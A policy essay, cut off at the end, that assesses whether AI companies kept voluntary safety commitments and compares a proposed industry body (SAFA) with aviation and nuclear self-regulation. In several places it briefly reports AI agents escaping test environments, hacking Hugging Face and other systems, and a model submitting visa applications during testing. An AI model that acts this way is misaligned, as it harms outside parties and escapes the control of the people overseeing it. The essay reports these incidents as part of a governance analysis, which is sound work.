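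In September 2025 the FAA began to give Boeing back the power to issue airworthiness certificates. At first, the two issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) says eight months of data showed comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and it let Boeing issue all of them from 20 July 2026. FAA inspectors are supposed to use the time they save to watch earlier stages of production, where they might notice problems such as a missing bolt.

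Alternating weeks was a sensible test, since the same factories built both sets of aircraft. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and wanted its authority back, so it had good reason to be careful during the trial. The FAA's announcement gives no figures for the two sets of weeks. Random, unannounced repeat checks like those in the Gujarat experiment would be a stronger test, and the FAA could run them now that the trial is over.

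The FAA certified two delayed versions of the MAX later in 2026. It approved the MAX 7 in August and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other critical systems. It approved the MAX 10 in October, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). In late November, Boeing was preparing a new 737 production line, but the FAA still had to audit it before deliveries could start (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

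FAA head Bryan Bedford told Shepardson that he wanted to be "more collaborative" with Boeing without softening the rules. Collaboration could help Boeing disclose problems early, but it could also make it harder for FAA specialists to insist on an expensive change, a difficulty the panel's interviewees had described.

### The limits of borrowed expertise

A regulator that relies on a company's expertise still needs enough of its own to know what to ask. Suppose a new airliner requires 1,000 safety findings, and the FAA has enough staff to make 100 of them. It makes 50 on systems that the manufacturer has identified as new or critical, and picks the other 50 at random from the remaining 950. If the manufacturer describes a dangerous system as routine, the FAA has a 1 in 19 chance of examining it. If that description saves the manufacturer $200 million, the penalty for being caught would have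 to exceed $3.8 billion to make the deception unprofitable on average.

Boeing's 2021 settlement came to $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and included a criminal penalty of about $244 million. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing far more than any fine, but the prospect of such losses had not made it more careful. Its managers seem more likely to have believed that pilots would cope with a fault in MCAS than to have knowingly risked crashes to save money. Heavier penalties do little to correct a mistaken belief like this. Correcting it takes an engineer who understands the system, does not share the company's assumptions and can delay the aircraft.

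People still disagree about whether that engineer has to work for the FAA. Several of Boeing's unit members noticed the problem with the sensor or knew about the simulator test, so the company's staff had the necessary expertise. Under the older system, they might have taken their doubts to the FAA specialist who had appointed them, but nobody can be sure that they would have, or that the FAA would have listened. The reformed system makes it safer for unit members to speak up, but the FAA's managers still decide what to do about the concerns they raise.

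## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

Unlike airliners, which the FAA must certify, AI models don't need certification from any American agency before release, so the public has mostly had to rely on AI companies' promises. The companies have kept many of these promises at least in part, but have rewritten some of the hardest ones.

### The main promises

| Date | Promise | Who signed | What outsiders could check |
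|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Eight White House commitments on testing, security and public reporting | 7 companies, later 16 | Published reports, but little about security |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework and stay within its limits | 16 companies, later 20 | Whether a framework exists |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Most leading Western labs, but not Meta | Little, because companies report mainly to the EU's AI Office |
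| June 2026 | Early access for US agencies to models that are good at hacking | Each developer decides | Very little |
| September 2026 | White House accord on controls and audits | 6 companies | Whether a company has hired an auditor |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first version of the White House commitments in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company whose next model was slightly less powerful than the best one available could have said that the promises did not apply. Eight more companies signed a version in September that covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

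At Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting out which dangerous abilities they would look for in their models and what they would do if they found them. They also said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Anthropic had published the first such framework in 2023. By late 2025, twelve companies had one (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

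The EU code is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both it and Meta still have to obey the Act.

Under the American access scheme, national security agencies get up to 30 days with a model before release but cannot approve or block the launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). OpenAI cooperated with a request of this kind that summer. It limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that the government could assess it, then released it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict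 its newest models, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing would harm it.

### The September 2026 accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed the White House accord on 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team with the authority to check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal;
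- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses the safeguards;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone above.

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced any way to enforce it. Trump also continued to oppose federal legislation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, describes the agreement as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

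The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The companies will hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

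AI companies keep making new promises before anyone has checked whether they kept the old ones. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the developers that agreed in early December to ten principles, drafted by a British foundation, for "human-centred" AI.

### Grades from 2026

The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

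The index grades safety practices in general, so a bad grade does not mean that a company broke a promise. DeepSeek, for example, never signed the White House or Seoul commitments. But the index's findings suggest that two companies that signed the Seoul commitments clearly breached them. Z.ai, which signed under its former name, Zhipu AI, still had not published a safety framework, and the reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies were more than a year past the deadline.

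The index also found that the four companies with the best grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. High grades and weakened pledges coincide here partly because a company with no framework has no pledge to weaken.

The grades should be read with some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers also decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less evidence of anything those companies do well in private. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their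 models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and said its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That objection is fair for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral lacks a full framework.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure whether companies kept a particular set of promises. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. Two researchers scored all 16 signers separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

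The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, did worst with 13 per cent.

Security for model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17 per cent and eleven companies at zero. (The paper elsewhere gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, it cannot exceed 21.) Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Describing defences in detail could help thieves, but most companies could probably have said more safely, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to score two-thirds.

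Companies also scored badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Scores were highest for labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92 per cent, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no models that produce either.

The July 2023 signers averaged 69 per cent and the September signers 45 per cent. This gap resembles the adverse selection in the badge example, but the type of company seems to matter more than when it signed. Six of the seven July signers were developers of leading models, and they averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent, about the same as the weaker September signers. Several of the later signers, such as Palantir and Salesforce, mostly build products on other companies' models, so promises about guarding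 the weights of a frontier model fit them poorly.

The study also has no baseline. A company that already tested its models in 2022 gets the same credit as one that started testing because of its promise, so the scores do not measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior.

### Scoring the frameworks

A company can keep a promise to publish a safety framework by publishing one that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues therefore scored the content of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

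Some of the low scores are understandable, because nobody yet knows how to measure certain AI risks. But a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The gap was widest for governance, where companies could copy methods that banks and nuclear operators have used for decades. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not provide for internal audits.

| Company | White House promises met by end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Governance in its framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
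|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 12% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Google met more than three-quarters of its White House promises but scored 12 per cent for governance, partly because its framework does not make clear which body decides whether a model is safe enough. In the 2026 index, it was still unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of its executives.

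### What public documents leave out

Suppose one lab follows nine of ten promised practices but publishes evidence of only five, while another follows six and documents all of them. The first would score 50 per cent and the second 60, although the first is more careful. The 2023 signers promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, so a zero on any other commitment may mean only that a company published nothing about it.

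The opposite error is more worrying. A company can publish excellent policies and ignore them when a deadline approaches. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks. In late September, as Duball recounts, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the autonomous hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack set off the autumn's debate about slowing down. No policy document would have revealed the ignored warnings. INPO found the weak supervision at Peach Bottom by sending people to watch the plant, and nobody yet does this routinely at AI labs.

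### Promises that changed under competition

Google made an early promise outside any safety framework in 2018, when it responded to employee protests by saying it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that pledge in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

In April 2025, OpenAI said in its revised framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

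OpenAI's reasoning makes some sense, because withholding a dangerous ability that is already freely available elsewhere protects few people. But Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry when several companies measure risk against their competitors. Suppose each of four labs allows itself to release a model up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market. If they release in turn, the last model could be 46 per cent riskier than the riskiest one at the start without any lab breaking its promise.

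Other disputes have been about when, or whether, companies must publish safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety report about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on terms they were free to define, "experimental" for Google and "frontier" for OpenAI. A report published after release can still help researchers, but by then people have already been using the model without it.

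Companies sometimes change their frameworks without explanation. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it might show such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may change its framework without changing its practices, but outsiders cannot tell without a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

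### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the most disputed change. In February 2026, version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

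A lab that pauses alone bears the whole burden and may make the world little safer, like a firm in the ten-firm example that adopts a precaution alone. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made its original promise, and that promise was valuable because it did not depend on what they did. The new promise lapses when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

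Anthropic was more open than xAI, since it announced the change and gave a reason. But *Silent Revision* records that Anthropic also removed a commitment about deleting model weights, which the announcement did not specifically mention.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, including from safety researchers and supporters of faster AI development, who disagree about much else. One signer, Max Tegmark, chairs the institute that had given Anthropic its highest grade in July. The two judgements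 are compatible, because that grade was only a C+.

Twelve days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic therefore slowed down alone, nine months after it had stopped promising to do so. That counts in its favour, but the company chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time.

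### The industry forum and the government consortium

The Frontier Model Forum, one of two bodies that might have held companies to their promises, does not inspect or fine its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum has published technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, given its members a way to share information about risks, and set up a research fund that began with about $10 million.

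The forum's six members had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for everyone else. The forum's reports may have helped, but its members are also the richest developers, with the largest safety teams and the most to publish, so they would probably have scored highest without it. As with Responsible Care, we can learn little about what a programme achieves from membership alone.

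The US government's AI Safety Institute launched a consortium of more than 200 members in February 2024 to help develop guidelines for testing models, managing risks and labelling AI-generated content. The institute published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The consortium cannot punish a company that ignores such guidance.

All 16 companies in the study got credit for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to the consortium. Wang and colleagues could not establish that members actually shared information about risks there, so they did not give companies credit for sharing based on membership alone. Only seven companies earned that credit, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum.

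### What now enforces the promises

Companies face outside pressure beyond what is written in their voluntary commitments. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

The EU can impose much larger penalties than California. According to The Next Web, since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue could gain $100 million by skipping a precaution, a single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if California always caught it. An EU fine of 3 per cent, or $600 million, would deter it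 if the chance of paying were more than one in six.

California's law also inadvertently encourages companies to write frameworks that are hard to break, because they can be fined for breaking them. Most of the frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. The EU's code is less vulnerable to this because it sets minimum criteria for what a framework must contain. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

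In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, possibly including those that advertise safeguards they do not use. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The investigation has not established that either company broke the law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so he is asking companies for voluntary cooperation while investigating two of them.

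The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning does not specify a penalty, but the government has other ways to put pressure on a lab.

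Private lawsuits may also turn promises into duties. Wildeford explains that courts often judge whether a company was negligent by what is normal in its industry. If most labs run a certain test, a lab that skips it may find it harder to defend itself after an accident, even if it never promised to run the test. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously.

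These pressures seem to have had some effect. The 2026 index found that five leading labs published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, though some still lacked measurable limits or independent audits.

### Free-riding, weak drafting or honest revision

Weak drafting explains a large part of the poor record on the 2023 commitments. Two careful researchers reading the same documents disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, often because the promises were vague. It is hard to say, for example, what would break a promise to "advance privacy". Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that state what counts as evidence, fit the company making them, and let the public check them. The September accord has improved by adding dates, but the public can check little beyond whether someone has been hired.

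Z.ai and Mistral are better examples of free-riding. They got whatever credit came with signing at Seoul but did not fully deliver a document that their competitors managed to write. They may have had other reasons, such as small safety teams, but they could have explained them.

The retreat from promises to pause is harder to classify. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that voluntary safety commitments tend to erode because competitors can undercut a company that spends money on safety. Four leading labs retreated, as that argument predicts, and at least two of them tied their remaining promises to what competitors do. An honest company might well make the same change, so the change alone does not show whether a company was looking for an excuse.

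A better test is whether the company then supports a rule that would bind everyone, which would remove its stated reason for changing its promise. Anthropic does fairly well, because Amodei has called for laws requiring audits and a slower pace. The index's reviewers thought that what the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said about safety did not match their companies' positions on legislation. Even for Anthropic, "honest revision" is a generous description. It knew it had competitors when it made the promise it changed in 2026, so it had either misjudged how much a pause would hurt it or promised more than it was willing to do.

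## Would an AI standards body have the same safeguards?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety body of their own by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and plan to run it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which cites people familiar with the matter.

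The companies have confirmed much less. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 15 September it was working on the idea with the other two. *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, confirmed the talks had been going on for weeks. The reported details of SAFA's tasks, leaders and membership all come from unnamed sources.

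### From a federal plan to a private one

SAFA grew out of Demis Hassabis's July proposal for a testing body under federal oversight. That month, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed on outside testing and on a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. Representatives of the three labs began meeting regularly and at first wanted a public supervisor. Two people told The Information they had seen a draft White House executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation.

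The order stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke to President Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. Unnamed sources disagree about what he said. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the regulator. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Trump called Zuckerberg, who did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the regulator's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach. That would still have been a large request, because a regulator's leaders can weaken it without any change to its powers.

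In *Gang of 3*, Duprey (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk each spoke to Trump and together talked him out of a federal body. They reportedly argued that it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Duprey gives no source for this account.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run both of the designs officials had been considering. One was modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, and the other on the film industry's voluntary age ratings. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, was the main advocate of the ratings design. He argued that film ratings had kept the government from intervening more forcefully, according to 张 in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, industries adopt standards to avoid such intervention, and Sacks openly presented this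 as an advantage.

The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest retelling of The Information's September report.

Zuckerberg also shaped the White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traces the idea for the accord to him through an unnamed source, and Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, relays reports that he drafted the text. If these reports are right, a leading opponent of the federal regulator wrote the penalty-free agreement that Washington got instead. He may well have believed he was protecting the public, since he had written in August that delaying American models by even a month would seriously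 endanger the country's lead over China.

### What SAFA would do

According to 李, the labs want SAFA to:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

Clarifying the promises companies have already made may be the most useful of these tasks, because many are too vague to tell whether a company has broken them.

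The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want to add more tests. FINRA hardly ever approves new financial products, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), so it offers little guidance on this question. Testing models before release would be closer to the FAA's certification of aircraft.

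People considered for chief executive, chair and other senior posts include Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Cailian Press reports that the labs have approached Krishnan. The labs had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

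Beth Barnes, who runs the AI-testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano are two possible scientific advisers. Both know the subject well, but Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. He would need to stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

Enforcement is the largest gap. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that nobody has specified SAFA's proposed powers. Its membership rules are also undecided. One person who had worked with the labs' existing forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by founding another institution, which may not solve the problem.

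### How SAFA compares with nuclear power and aviation

| Condition | US nuclear power | US aviation | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong, because one accident could close every plant | Weaker, because a crash mainly hurts the companies involved | Disputed among the companies |
| Number of firms | 26 operating companies in 2010 | Many airlines, few makers of airliners | 3 founders, perhaps a dozen frontier labs |
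| Detecting breaches | Teams of about 20 visit each plant | Inspectors, pilots' reports, flight recorders and radar | Accredited auditors, with unknown access |
| Penalty | Bad grades, costlier insurance, closure | Fines, grounding, limits on production | Not set out |
| Insurer | Expects members to join INPO | Can see which airlines passed an audit | None reported |
| Public regulator behind it | NRC | FAA | None planned |
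| Independent investigator | Only occasionally, as in 1979 | NTSB | None reported |
| Outsiders on the board | Few, but a majority on training panels | Unions and the FAA review pilots' reports | Well-known candidates, unknown voting rules |
| Cost of staying outside | Possible loss of insurance | Loss of partners that require an audit | None reported |

SAFA's three founding companies can watch each other closely, but three may be too few. FINRA can expel one of its thousands of brokers with little loss, while SAFA would lose a third of its founders and perhaps a third of its money by expelling one. Each founder could reasonably expect the other two to avoid expelling it. If the members judge each other's conduct, two labs could also vote to punish their main competitor. Both problems are good reasons to have outsiders decide the cases and to have penalties short of expulsion.

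### Did the hacks harm every lab?

Rees thought nuclear operators policed one another because an accident at any plant threatened them all. The AI hacks of 2026 allow a rough test of whether an incident at one AI lab similarly threatens the others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, and Anthropic's agents also hacked outside systems. If labs do share this risk, these incidents should have hurt developers that weren't involved.

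The two companies involved faced most of the legal trouble, including the class action and the FTC's subpoenas, but the political trouble spread to others. The FTC said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The White House task force told labs in general to report incidents.

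*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind joined Anthropic in arguing for industry-led standards while governments were examining the hacks. This would be consistent with a company expecting to be harmed by its competitors' mistakes, but Google might have done it anyway because the head of its own AI lab proposed the standards body.

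None of this is as serious as Three Mile Island, after which even a utility with an excellent record had reason to fear losing its reactors. A developer with no hacks on its record has so far had to fear only an audit and some questions from officials, and it may even have gained customers. Researchers could check whether businesses left OpenAI for other labs after the hack, or bought less from all of them. Share prices would be less informative than they were after Bhopal, because Google and Meta earn much of their money from advertising and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public.

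Shared fate also motivates only executives who believe in it. Nvidia's Huang called the warnings about AI "irresponsible" two days after Amodei's September essay appeared. Nvidia has more to lose from a slowdown than from most hacks. Duprey reports that its obligations to suppliers had reached $279 billion, which it would still owe if labs bought fewer chips. Nvidia is not a frontier lab, but it signed the White House accord and seems to have had some influence over whether a federal body would be created.

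The law could give AI labs a shared fate where the market has not, as the Price-Anderson Act does by making nuclear operators share the cost of accidents. Suppose an AI accident causes $10 billion of harm, the responsible lab pays the first $6 billion, and four other labs split the rest equally. Each of the four would owe $1 billion for another lab's mistake, so it would have a strong reason to pay for good inspections. If the responsible lab did not have to pay first, the scheme would encourage carelessness.

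### Catching and punishing a member

SAFA could use the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit for inspections like INPO's, but borrowing inspectors from other companies would be harder. Most nuclear operators did not compete for customers when INPO began, whereas an OpenAI engineer inside Anthropic would see a competitor's research worth billions of dollars. SAFA would probably need its own permanent staff, paid as well as the labs' engineers and barred from joining a lab for a time after inspecting it.

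Inspectors also need definite limits to check a lab against, and the Future of Life Institute found that some labs' frameworks still lack numerical thresholds. SAFA would therefore have to write measurable rules before its accredited auditors could do much.

Accrediting auditors would not stop labs from choosing the most lenient one. SAFA could prevent this cheaply by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, as the Gujarat experiment did. The three labs could agree to this now, and insisting on picking their own auditors would suggest that they want lenient audits.

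A penalty is harder to arrange without a law. Suppose skipping a month of testing earns a lab $300 million, and auditors catch this half the time. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million. Each member could deposit $1 billion with an independent trustee and lose it for a serious breach. Lawyers would have to draft this carefully, because American courts can refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that far exceeds the harm done. A panel of outsiders would also have to decide what counts as a serious breach, because the labs would probably define it very narrowly.

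SAFA could start with the simpler step of publishing every breach. This would go further than INPO, which keeps its grades private, and would give customers and insurers information they could act on. But publicity does not stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally. Stopping the lab requires a power like the one the NRC used at Peach Bottom, and the European Commission's powers may not extend to research and testing.

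### Developers outside the club

Most AI developers would start outside SAFA. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading labs' models.

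Open-weight developers can free-ride in a particularly damaging way. If SAFA's members hold back a dangerous ability and an outsider later publishes a model that has it, the members' restraint has only delayed public access to it. Nobody can recall the model once it is published, so a fine or an expulsion would come too late. If the members' precautions make governments and the public less worried about AI, the outsider also benefits without having taken them.

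Even a careful lab achieves little by slowing down on its own. In November, Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI, though it is continuing smaller-scale research. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. At that rate, each day of delay at Anthropic postpones them by one to two hours.

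A simple example, which is not the forecasters' model, shows why the figure can be so low. Suppose three labs would reach a dangerous ability on days 100, 103 and 110, and each can delay its work by 42 days.

| Labs that delay by 42 days | Day on which the first lab reaches the ability |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The leader | 103 |
| The leader and the second lab | 110 |
| All three | 142 |

If the leader slows down alone, it gives up 42 days to gain the world three. The gain is 10 days with two labs and 42 with three. A slowdown therefore depends heavily on the last close competitor to join, which could refuse unless it gets something in return.

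If the example also includes a foreign developer that would reach the ability on day 280, the three labs can delay by up to 180 days before it overtakes them, and any further delay gains nothing. SAFA can therefore delay its members' work by roughly the length of their lead. That lead might last longer, because some outsiders train their models on the outputs of the leading labs' models and would slow down when the leaders did. It might also be shorter, because outsiders can continue their own research even if the leading labs stop publishing or selling new models.

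The estimated postponement is small, but six weeks of extra safety work could make Anthropic's next model safer even if every other lab carried on. According to Stan, Altman also told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down. Two labs slowing down on their own terms still falls far short of a joint standard, because neither can check how much the other has slowed.

Outsiders do not accept that they are free-riders. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. 财联社 reports a related worry that compliance costs would become another barrier for small labs. SAFA could partly address these concerns by giving small developers votes and paying for their tests. Bringing in developers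 who had no part in writing the rules would reduce free-riding but would also make any bias in those rules more harmful.

Commercial partners could make staying out expensive, as they did for chemical distributors and airlines. Large customers and cloud providers could require a SAFA certificate before they use or host a model. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI as well as selling cloud computing, so a developer they turned away might suspect them of blocking a competitor. If they refused jointly, they would raise the same antitrust problems as any boycott.

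Such pressure would also do little about Chinese models that people can download and run on their own machines. Reaching their developers will take agreements between governments. Stan notes that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI in September, but inspections of Chinese labs are still a long way off.

### Who chooses the yardstick

SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. This may be its most valuable power to its members. A lab could obey every rule and still gain an advantage by helping to choose a benchmark on which its own models looked harmless.

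The labs are already arguing in public about one measure. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each lab show it has adequate safeguards before passing one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

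Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

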